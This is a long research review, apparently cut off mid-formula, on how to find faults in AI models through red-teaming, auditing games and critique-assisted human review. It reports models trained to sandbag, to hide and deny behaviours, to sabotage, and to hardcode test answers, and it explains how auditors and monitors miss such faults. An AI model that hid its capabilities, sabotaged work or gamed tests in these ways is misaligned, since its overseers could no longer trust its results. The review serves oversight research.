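Within one programme, a participant's chance of finding a kth bug fell in proportion to k^(−1.85), so a tenth find was about 70 times rarer than a first. Maillart and colleagues attribute this to differences in skills and ways of thinking. Each person can find certain bugs, and after that, further hours produce little. Maillart and colleagues recommend spending money on recruiting new participants rather than on keeping those who have already done well.

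A manager should count n as the number of different people searching, not the total weeks they work. Suppose only one person in twenty thinks in a way that would expose a particular fault. Hiring one red-teamer for twenty weeks gives a 5% chance of finding it, however diligent that person is. Hiring twenty people for a week each gives a 64% chance, if a week is long enough for the right person to find it. The wage bill is the same, though recruiting and briefing twenty people costs more.

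### Red-teaming by crowds

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public red-teaming competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI models to break rules set by their operators. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model broke each targeted rule at least once. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a later competition with 464 participants and 8,648 successful attempts.

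Neither figure is a count of distinct faults. The second competition removed exact duplicates, but thousands of slightly different prompts may still exploit one weakness. To find out whether more participants would help, a company needs to sort the successes into distinct faults and see how the count grows as people join. In the first competition, participants broke every rule on the target list. More participants could only have found new ways to break those rules, which would help with repairs but wouldn't show the company whether rules missing from the list could be broken.

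Other exercises have aimed for a wider range of people. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a US pilot open to any adult resident, which enrolled 457 people, and a Singaporean challenge on cultural bias that covered nine countries and languages. Someone who speaks only English has a p of practically zero for an insult that works only in Thai, however long they search.

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people from groups that are often stereotyped tried to get harmful output from a language model. In 45-minute sessions, they made 82 attempts, 52 of which succeeded, an average of 2.6 successes per person. The study's figures include no comparison group, so they don't show whether other people would have found less. Participants also reported high effort and considerable frustration, a burden that wages don't reflect.

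An unsuccessful search doesn't prove much either. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), red teams often miss bugs, especially when they have limited access or resources, and results depend on who is on the team and what instructions they get. By the formula, fifteen people finding nothing is good evidence against a fault with p = 0.31, but they would have an 86% chance of missing a fault with p = 0.01.

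### Red-teaming by software

Software can make far more attempts than a person. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 security puzzles involving language models. Users who automated at least some of their attempts on a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for users who worked only by hand. But on some puzzles that needed a creative idea, people who succeeded by hand did so about five times faster.

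The gap probably overstates what automation adds. Users chose their own method, and people who can write attack scripts are likely to be more skilled and more determined than average. Mulla and colleagues classified sessions partly by the number of requests, labeling those with ten or fewer as manual and those with more than 1,000 as automated, so someone who gave up after five tries counted as a failure of manual work. They also work for the company that runs the puzzle site. And each puzzle had a definite goal, whereas a red-teamer looking for unknown faults first has to think of something to look for.

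Combining manual and automated work may be better. Among the users who automated, more than half also worked on the same puzzle by hand, often exploring first and then writing a script to try variations. They solved 63.1% of their puzzles, compared with 76.9% for pure automation. But people may have switched methods because a puzzle was hard, so the lower rate is only weak evidence against combining them.

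Rerunning an automated tester that does the same thing every time finds nothing new, so it isn't equivalent to adding another searcher. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) compared AI models that repeatedly tested one deliberately weak system. One model fully succeeded in 85% of its runs. Another succeeded in only 56%, but it took 98 different routes in 100 runs. The first is better for confirming that a known weakness is still there, and the second for finding out how many weaknesses there are.

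Practitioners may be slower to adopt such tools than these results suggest. Of the 15 red-teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025), 11 had high hopes for automation but didn't rely on the tools available to them. Their complaints included inaccuracy and a poor fit with their needs.

### Auditing games

The success of a search for unknown faults is hard to measure because nobody knows how many there were to find. Researchers get around this with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden fault and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is.

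In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the reward system used to train it. They gave four teams different access to the model, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill, and the same people can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

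AI agents can repeat a search, since each run starts with no memory of the last. In Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent played the same game and won 13% of the time. To win, it needed both interpretability tools, which show what is happening inside a model, and a search engine for the model's training data. The agent tended to get stuck on its first idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

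According to the formula, four independent runs are enough for a 43% chance that at least one succeeds. If "many" means well over four, either the agents shared some blind spots or the pooling step sometimes discarded the right answer. In both cases, adding copies of the same agent helped less than adding independent searchers would have.

The auditors lost badly in a harder game. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team of three or four people five models and asked which were sandbagging, that is, hiding how capable they were during tests. Two were sandbagging, and the other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as switching languages, meant to mislead the auditors. After 160 person-hours, the team had classified only one model correctly, while tossing a coin would have classified about 2.5 correctly on average. The team had missed one of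 the sandbaggers and accused all three harmless models.

Most of the team's methods relied on reading answers and trying different prompts. The sandbaggers had learned to imitate a weaker model, so their answers looked like those of a model that really was weaker. More people reading the same answers would probably not have helped. For the second round, the team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance, and the team identified the one it had missed. But training sometimes also improved the harmless models, and the team still got only two out of five right.

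The discovery formula leaves out these false alarms, which somebody has to check. In the Lucent inspections, only 13% of the issues reviewers noted while reading alone were true defects. A tool that doubles the faults found but flags ten times as many suspected faults may leave a team worse off, unless they are quick to check.

### When a good tool doesn't help the investigator

*AuditBench* is a much larger test of auditing tools. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run the agent could make ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

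| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Unusual ways of prompting the model, with prompts written by the agent | about 35% |
| The best of these, with a second AI writing many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated red-teaming program | 30.9% |
| Answers from a version of the model adjusted to be more honest | 22.3% |

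The second and third rows involve the same basic technique, which helped the agent only when a second model applied it thoroughly. In two thirds of the runs that offered the third row's technique without the second model, the agent never used it.

Other tools made the agent worse. The adjusted model's answers often described faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. Agents that read Petri's reports asked the model about a third as many questions of their own. They found one behaviour, giving in to users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17, but found another, a strong concern for animal welfare, in only 37 instead of 60. The comparison is a little unfair to Petri, because its standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage and weren't designed to cover every behaviour in the test.

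For some faults, the right tool was worth many extra runs. One group of models had a bias against AI regulation. On one of these models, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 15 of 16 with the best tools. By the formula, it would take 43 independent runs with chat alone to match the chance of success of a single run with those tools. None of the interpretability tools helped find another behaviour, giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise, so a team that relied on them would probably have missed it, however large the team was.

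The benefits also depended on how the model had learned its behaviour. On the most difficult group of models, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve tools lowered it. A company that tests a new tool only on easy examples could therefore pay for one that does not help with the models it is worried about.

Sometimes the agent had good evidence but didn't understand it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. An interpretability tool's output pointed to competitive programming, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues had tested their tools separately by checking whether the output contained useful clues, but these results were a poor guide to whether the agent would succeed. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and the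 researchers expect that more capable agents may need less help. The study included no human auditors, who may also handle ambiguous clues better.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts of test conversations, scored and summarized each one, and wrote an overall report on each model. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and classified all five correctly.

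The automated auditor's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had nearly always recognised sabotage in individual transcripts, but averaging thousands of them hid the evidence because even the harmless models sometimes misbehaved. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. Reading all 2,100 at three minutes each would have taken 105 hours. None of the saboteurs had been trained to hide their sabotage, so the result is weak evidence about models that would hide it.

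## Tools that help a reviewer judge an item

A reviewer can look at a faulty item and miss what is wrong with it. One remedy is a critique model, a language model that reads a question and an answer and comments on the answer's flaws. Some of its comments will be wrong, so the reviewer has to check them, but checking whether line 40 of a program contains a bug is usually much less work than searching the whole program for one.

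### How developers train a critique model

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) built an early tool of this kind at OpenAI, described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. Labellers wrote questions about short texts, such as what a story's setting is, and a model answered with a brief summary. Labellers then wrote critiques of these summaries, noting, for example, that a summary failed to mention that the story takes place in a video game. The researchers trained the model to imitate the critiques. Labellers also marked the model's own critiques as helpful or unhelpful, and the model learned to predict these marks so it could put its best critiques first.

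In the test, labellers listed every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight of the model's critiques and could adopt any of them with a click. The assisted labellers found about 50% more flaws, though the largest increase was in minor ones. Some summaries contained a flaw that their writer had planted. Labellers working alone found 27% of these flaws, and assisted labellers found 45%. The writers who planted the flaws judged 73% of the unaided critiques valid and 71% of the assisted ones, so false alarms hardly changed. Assisted labellers took slightly longer because they had more to write, so the tool is worth its cost only if the extra flaws found are worth that much.

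A later OpenAI model, CriticGPT, learned from ranked critiques. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) started with code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors inserted a subtle bug into the code and described it as if they had caught it in a code review. The researchers asked them for bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three tries. Each contractor then ranked four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one made from the contractor's own description. The researchers used these rankings for RLHF, with a reward model that scored critiques instead of answers.

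The inserted bugs gave contractors an answer key. Without one, a contractor has to work out whether an obscure complaint about a Python library is true, and may never notice a serious bug that all four critiques miss. Critics trained only on unaltered code did far worse.

CriticGPT generates 28 candidate critiques of a piece of code, adds a bonus to each one's reward score for every passage it comments on, and picks the critique with the highest total. A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also raise more false alarms, so a team can adjust the balance between recall and precision without retraining.

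### Bugs caught and false alarms

Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed code without help, taking a median of about 50 minutes per item, or roughly $42 in wages at $50 an hour. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, as did ordinary ChatGPT when asked for a critique. On code with bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones in 63% of cases.

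McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments. Many also didn't know the library the code used, and some bugs were very hard to find. A second contractor from the same pool would probably have lacked the same knowledge, so adding people would have helped less than the panel formulas for independent reviewers predict.

In the assisted condition, contractors opened a review form that already contained CriticGPT's comments. They often kept a comment unchanged or deleted it, but less often added their own. Their reviews were much more complete than those of contractors working alone, and caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT by itself. Adding a contractor improved precision. CriticGPT alone reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did, and assisted contractors fell in between. Whether that improvement is worth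 a contractor's wages depends on how much time a programmer loses to each false alarm.

The test has gaps that matter for a budget. The programs were short, and bugs that people insert differ from those models make. Nobody trained a model on the assisted reviews to see whether it wrote better code. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics could add consistent biases to the labels, which might make the trained model worse.

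Both studies also tested models that are now old. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. It classed 44% of the findings as expired and another 34% as weakened. The expired findings were mostly failures that newer models no longer show, so a 2024 critic's false-alarm rate is a poor guide to a current critic's. Only three findings had grown stronger, including AI judges' preference for their own output and models' tendency to praise whatever the user already likes. Reviewers therefore have reason to be careful with a critic from the same family as the model under review, and to ask for an assistant's opinion before giving their own.

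### A second rater or a critique

McAleese and colleagues came close to directly comparing an extra reviewer with a better tool. They used answers from ChatGPT's training data that one contractor had rated flawless, most of them not about code. In one exercise, a second contractor rated such answers without help and gave 6% of them a poor rating. In another, a contractor read CriticGPT's critiques while reviewing only the answers in which it had reported a problem. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating.

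The 6% is a share of all the answers that the second contractors rated, while the 24% is a share of only those that CriticGPT flagged, so dividing 24 by 6 doesn't show that the critique catches four times as many faults. If CriticGPT flags a proportion f of the answers, contractors with critiques downgrade 0.24f of the total. The table applies this to 10,000 answers that a first rater called flawless.

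| Share flagged, f | Assisted reviews needed | Answers downgraded with a critique | Answers downgraded by unaided second raters who read all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 240 | 600 |
| 25% | 2,500 | 600 | 600 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 1,200 | 600 |

Below f = 25%, the second raters find more faults, but they need many more reviews to do so. Per hundred reviews, the contractors with critiques downgraded 24 answers, four times the second raters' 6. This ratio doesn't measure how much a critique helps someone judge, because CriticGPT also chose which answers the contractors reviewed. The flagged answers were probably worse than average, and an unaided rater reading only those might have downgraded well over 6%. A fair test would need another group of contractors to read the flagged answers without the critiques. Some contractors may also have accepted false critiques, which would inflate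 the 24%.

### People where the tool is unsure

Jain and colleagues tested recruits and an AI rater on the same 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The reference label was the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers. The AI rater, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for fact-checking, matched this label 87.7% of the time, more often than the recruits did individually or in panels.

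The AI rater's confidence was the share of its sampled verdicts that agreed with its majority verdict. This measure was fairly well calibrated, meaning that the rater was right more often when its confidence was higher. The researchers accepted its verdict wherever confidence was above 62% and gave the other 280 sentences to panels. On those sentences the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the panels 71.3%. Overall accuracy therefore rose by

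(280 / 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 percentage points

to 89.3%. When panels could also see the AI's search results and the evidence it had quoted, they were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences.

| Who gives the verdict | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| A panel averaging 5.5 people | 80.6% |
| The AI rater | 87.7% |
| The AI rater, with panels for its low-confidence sentences | 89.3% |
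| The same, with evidence shown to the panels | 91.3% |

At $2 per rating, panels would cost about $21,000 for all the sentences but only about $3,100 for the 280, and the smaller set would contribute to a much better result. Human time was most useful on the 15% of sentences where the AI tool did badly and people did less badly. Sending those sentences to people would not have helped if people had been wrong on the same ones as the tool.

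The top two figures are probably a little too high. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured its benefit, though a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone. The evidence panels included people who had taken part in earlier rounds, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised the panels' accuracy.

### Evidence or a verdict

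The second round of experiments gives the fairest comparison of types of assistance. Ten separate groups of about 72 people each rated sentences at the same time. One group worked unaided, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output, which could include search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdicts and a confidence score. One of these nine groups saw a debate, which consisted of two full sets of output, one making the case that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not.

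In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk given before the results were in, Bridgers (2024) described how an assistant can raise raters' overall accuracy yet make them less accurate than they would have been alone whenever it is wrong. The table therefore splits the 280 low-confidence sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right. It covers single ratings from five of the ten groups.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
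|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| A debate | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

The 45% is estimated from the other figures in its row. Raters who saw reasoning and verdicts followed the AI whether it was right or wrong, so most of the benefit disappeared. Neither confidence scores nor warnings that the output might be misleading stopped this over-reliance.

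Evidence on its own helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong, probably because the AI could find a relevant source and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. A rater who saw only the quotation could use the source without adopting the AI's conclusion. Plain search results may have left raters too much work. The debate had twice as much text as any other version, and the researchers hadn't trained the model to argue both sides, so its poor results are weak evidence about debate in general.

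Whether to show verdicts depends on how often they are right. Let c be the share of sentences on which the AI's verdict is right, and assume that the percentages in the table stay the same as c changes. A single rater's accuracy is then

with evidence: 0.793c + 0.640(1 − c)

with reasoning and verdicts: 0.86c + 0.45(1 − c)

and the AI's accuracy alone is simply c. Evidence is better than verdicts until c reaches about 74%. Above about 76%, the AI alone is more accurate than a rater with either. Showing people verdicts is the best choice only in the narrow band between, and in most cases a team should either withhold the verdict or accept it without a human. The percentages wouldn't really stay fixed, because sentences that are easy for the AI tend to be easier for people too. Still, in a later round with more practised raters, the best confidence threshold for handing sentences to people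 was never above 75%, whatever assistance they had.

These results also allow a rough comparison between giving a rater evidence and adding more raters. On the 280 sentences, one person with evidence was right 73.3% of the time, while the first round's unaided panels were right 71.3% of the time. At $50 an hour, a rating with evidence cost about $3.40 at the follow-up's pace of 14.8 ratings an hour, while 5.5 unaided ratings cost $11 at the first round's pace. The comparison is inexact because the figures come from different rounds, and it leaves out the cost of building the tool. But a team that already has such a tool would probably do better to show its evidence to one person than to ask several people without it.

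The evidence result could be due to chance. Its p-value was 0.023, so a difference at least this large would arise about once in 43 trials if evidence had no effect. With nine types of assistance, at least one such result would occur by chance almost a fifth of the time if the comparisons were independent.

### Practice and pay

By the third round, many of the raters had fact-checked before, and the accuracy of single unaided ratings on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence made no significant difference to these raters. When the low-confidence sentences went to people, overall accuracy was 90.3% with unaided panels and 90.5% with panels that saw evidence. Showing single raters the AI's full output, including verdicts and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The AI was right on only 60.5% of those sentences, so following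 it would reduce a practised rater's accuracy more than a less practised rater's.

Training is therefore a third use for the money, and it can make a tool less valuable. But the study doesn't measure the effect of a training course. The raters had practised on this task and on other teams' fact-checking tasks, and the weaker ones may have stopped taking part. The benefit for panels is also unclear. Jain and colleagues report 80.6% for the first-round panels in the main text but 84.7% in an appendix. The third-round panels reached 85.8% with fewer ratings per sentence. If the appendix is right, practice mostly removed random errors that a majority vote would have corrected.

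Removing slips is valuable for the chatbot team, which mostly has one person review each answer. Suppose a 40-hour course raises the reviewers' chance of recognising a fault by 7.6 percentage points, the same as the improvement in single ratings, from 60% to 67.6%. The ten reviewers see about 150 faulty answers a week, so they would catch about 11 more. The course costs $20,000 in wages, plus the trainer's fee. Getting the same improvement by hiring new reviewers would cost about $2,500 a week, or about $220 per extra fault caught. Counting only wages, the course is cheaper if reviewers stay for more than eight weeks after it, which is not guaranteed in a trade with many short contracts.

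Paying raters for accuracy helped much less. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly wage if at least 80% of their ratings were right. Unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences rose from 67.3% to 68.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the sentences the AI got wrong, the bonus did help unaided raters, raising their accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1%. But raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still followed its mistakes, even when offered the bonus.

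### When the tool judges worse than the reviewers

Even a capable model is a poor judge of some questions. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI models to choose between proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had written the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field had scored them. The test has 92 pairs in which one researcher strongly preferred one proposal. Other researchers' scores agreed with that preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and nearly all the others were too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing.

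Some of the models' errors came from biases that a reviewer could easily pass on. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Hiding the question improved the models' results on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

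The human lead is less certain than it looks. The only reference label for a proposal is what researchers think of it, so the test measures agreement with a small group of people and can't reveal a mistake they share. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is also uncertain by about 10 points either way.

Models can do much better when an experiment can settle the question. Anthropic asked AI agents to make a model less deceptive, as measured by safety benchmarks, and the agents' best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. A team could reasonably trust a tool to rank fixes for a measurable fault without letting it decide which faults are worth studying.

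For that second kind of decision, the money has to go mostly to people, and good human judgements are expensive. When Baig and colleagues first collected opinions, two researchers ranked a pair of proposals the same way only 53% of the time. Agreement was no higher, at 49%, after the researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Keeping only the judgements that researchers were strongly confident about raised agreement to 59% before discussion and 68% after it, but meant discarding more than four fifths of the comparisons. The scoring and discussion took about 90 hours of researchers' time, or roughly an hour for each of the 92 pairs in the final test. By comparison, an unaided fact-checker in Jain and colleagues' first round needed less than two and a half minutes per sentence.

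## Why assisted reviewers repeat the tool's mistakes

In a study by Jain and colleagues, fact-checkers became slightly more accurate on average when they saw an AI's reasoning and verdicts, but much less accurate on the sentences the AI got wrong. Psychologists found the same pattern in simulated cockpits long before ChatGPT.

### Two accuracies behind one average

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students kept a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. During the session, 100 events called for a button press. Half the students had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to press. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on another six. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right.

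| Correct responses | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 82% | 94% |
| 12 events on which it was silent or wrong | 99% | 47% |
| All 100 events | 84% | 89% |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.2. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions.

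Let a be the share of items on which a tool is right, q₁ the reviewer's accuracy on those items and q₀ the reviewer's accuracy on the rest. The reviewer's overall accuracy is then

a·q₁ + (1 − a)·q₀

If the tool's output stands unless the reviewer changes it, the reviewer improves on the tool by

(1 − a)·q₀ − a·(1 − q₁)

which is the share of items the reviewer corrects minus the share the reviewer spoils. Per 100 events, the students with the aid corrected 5.6 of its failures and got 5.0 events wrong on which it was right. On balance they added less than one correct response to what the aid would have achieved if they had simply obeyed it.

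A reviewer can't improve on a tool that is already right, so the reason for keeping a person is to catch the tool's mistakes. A manager who looks only at average accuracy may buy a tool that makes reviewers more accurate when it is right (q₁) and not notice that their accuracy when it is wrong (q₀) has fallen sharply.

### A larger test on AI safety tasks

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured both parts in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, using 3,957 items from eight datasets. The tasks included spotting deceptive messages, deciding whether a household robot should refuse an unsafe plan, and looking up facts. For each item, they collected three judgements with no assistance and three with each of two forms of assistance, for a total of 35,613 judgements from 416 people. They counted the most common answer in each set of three as the panel's verdict.

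In one form of assistance, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three possible answers, each with a short justification. The answers appeared in random order, and raters didn't see which one the model favoured. In the other, Google's Gemini 3 Flash split the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

| | All items | Model right | Model wrong |
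|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance, split by Sonnet's answers | 62.5% | 76% | 36.7% |
| Possible answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 84% | 20.6% |
| No assistance, split by Gemini's answers | 62.5% | 78% | 36.2% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 64.5% | 89% | 21.8% |

The overall figures barely changed, but the panels corrected far fewer of the model's errors. On detailed unsafe plans for the robot, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions and to 84.9% with Gemini's questions.

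Offering alternatives didn't prevent this. On one deception dataset, when Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. They couldn't see the ranking, so perhaps the justification for the top-ranked answer was more persuasive.

Gemini's smaller questions were meant to direct people to the parts that were hard for the model. But on a dataset about cultural knowledge, the model filled in the answers to 96% of them, so people mostly checked its answers. The questions could also mislead. In one item, raters had to say which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred, and all three unassisted raters were right. The three assisted raters were shown a question from Gemini about which reply validated the user's concern with more empathy and detail, with the reply the user had not preferred filled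 in as the answer. All three chose that reply.

### What weakens the comparison

Shi and colleagues ran the three conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They also couldn't afford to test both forms of assistance with both models. The difference between 61.7% and 64.5% may therefore come from the models rather than the form of assistance.

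"Model wrong" refers to the model's answers in a separate test, which didn't always match the advice raters saw. On two datasets, the tested models could search the web but the assistants couldn't. This may help explain why Sonnet's suggestions lowered accuracy by 26 points on the one made up of factual questions.

On the same factual questions, assistance at first looked worse than it was because of a mistake in the data. Some older ratings had no label, and the software counted them as unassisted, so the unassisted panels had about seven people and the assisted ones about three. The larger panels did better because more people voted, which reversed the apparent effect of assistance. Shi and colleagues removed the old ratings. They also found that their software had discarded 26% of the unassisted ratings on the cultural questions because people had typed their answers in an unexpected format,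 which had made Gemini's assistance look better than it was. Any team that compares a tool with unaided reviewers can make either mistake, so it should check that the panels on both sides are the same size and that it has discarded equally few answers from each.

The fall from about 36% to about 21% is harder to explain away because it appeared with two models and two quite different designs. But the researchers chose datasets on which a model scored below 70%, so the fall may be larger or smaller on easier work.

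### Choosing between the person and the tool

People and models made different mistakes often enough that each could have corrected some of the other's. Unassisted panels were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78.0% of items, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone.

Shi and colleagues tried to get some of this gain by using confidence to choose between the person and the model, testing 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-model pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the average was 0.3 percentage points below the better of the person and the model. Across all test items pooled, taking the more confident side did gain 0.9 points with unassisted panels, about 7% of what perfect choices would have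 gained.

The models were often confident when wrong. Between a right and a wrong answer, Sonnet stated higher confidence in the right one about 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. On 39 unsafe robot plans that people judged correctly, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer five times out of five, so a rule based on consistency kept the wrong answer. On one fact-checking task, Jain and colleagues gained 1.6 points by routing, but the confidence of another team's tool may not work as well.

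Routing also works less well if reviewers have already seen the tool's output. In one item, a trading program admitted to its manager that it had considered an insider tip. Sonnet wrongly called the message deceptive, but with low confidence, so a router would have passed it to a person. All three unassisted raters were right, and all three who had seen Sonnet's suggestions were wrong. If routing is meant to provide a second opinion on the tool's doubtful verdicts, the reviewer should probably work without seeing the tool's answer.

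### Earlier experiments

Shi and colleagues' results fit a broader pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

Much depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. One team had used the same design for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. On pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also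 better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The same researchers have since built a version of the review that covers only generative AI and is kept up to date by AI agents. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) now puts the gain over people alone at 0.53 and the loss against the better of people alone or AI alone at 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results include a test of the AI alone, and the researchers ran only small checks of the agents' work, so the exact figures matter less than the fact that both reviews found the same pattern. In both, the results varied enormously between experiments.

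A tool can therefore help skilled reviewers at first, then improve until a manager has reason to do without them, at least on the measured task. Until then, the assistance will keep looking worthwhile when managers compare assisted reviewers with unaided ones.

### Saving effort

Agreeing with a tool is usually less work than disagreeing. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 people who checked greenhouse gas figures taken from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a suggested value presented as an AI's. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves so that they could control the errors. All participants had to mark wrong values as incorrect, and half also had to type in the right ones.

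People who had to type a correction rejected fewer suggestions and let more wrong ones through. Again, this didn't show in overall accuracy, which was 68% for them compared with 66% for the others, because they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. A team that cares most about missed errors could let reviewers flag an error with one click and have someone else correct it.

Whether the tool's first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong made no clear difference to how participants treated the next seven. Attitudes to AI mattered more. People who had expressed scepticism in a survey a week earlier caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although fewer than half of the participants had taken the survey.

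Participants caught 82% of misspelt numbers but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules, so many of them may have tried hard and still missed the second kind. The experiment had no group without suggestions, so it can't show how many of these errors people would have made anyway.

The students in Skitka's study underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, so overrating it doesn't explain why they followed it. Those who said it let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. A warning that a tool is fallible may therefore do little good, since people can believe the warning and still leave the checking to the tool.

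### Starting from a filled-in answer

A pre-filled answer can influence even people who are willing to change it. This is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first value one sees. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2026), 18 people marked and labeled events in surveillance videos, with and without a model's suggestions. The suggestions cut the average time per video from 190 to 146 seconds.

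People accepted only 24% of the suggested segments unchanged, so they weren't simply approving whatever the tool suggested. But agreement between annotators still rose from 0.62 to 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while their agreement with the group's combined answer rose only from 0.63 to 0.64. Most of the convergence was in where events began and ended, and the variety of labels fell only slightly. This convergence may be harmless tidying, or it may be a sign that everyone was adjusting the same starting point, and a study of 18 people is too small to show which.

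Agreement is a poor measure of quality once reviewers share a tool. Beck and colleagues point out that it can overstate quality when several annotators have seen the same suggestions. A manager who judges a new tool by whether reviewers agree more often could therefore favor one that leads them to make the same mistakes.

### Pay that doesn't reward catching errors

Shi and colleagues' raters earned a flat $15 for a session of about an hour, so nobody earned more by catching the model's errors. Paying for correct answers would reward raters for catching them, but it becomes very expensive when the tool is good, as Yin, Su and Li (2026) explain in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

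Suppose the tool is wrong with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which is also the chance of catching an error if there is one. The final answer is then right with probability 1 − p(1 − e). If the effort costs the reviewer the equivalent of e²/2 dollars and each right answer earns R dollars, the reviewer does best by choosing

e = Rp

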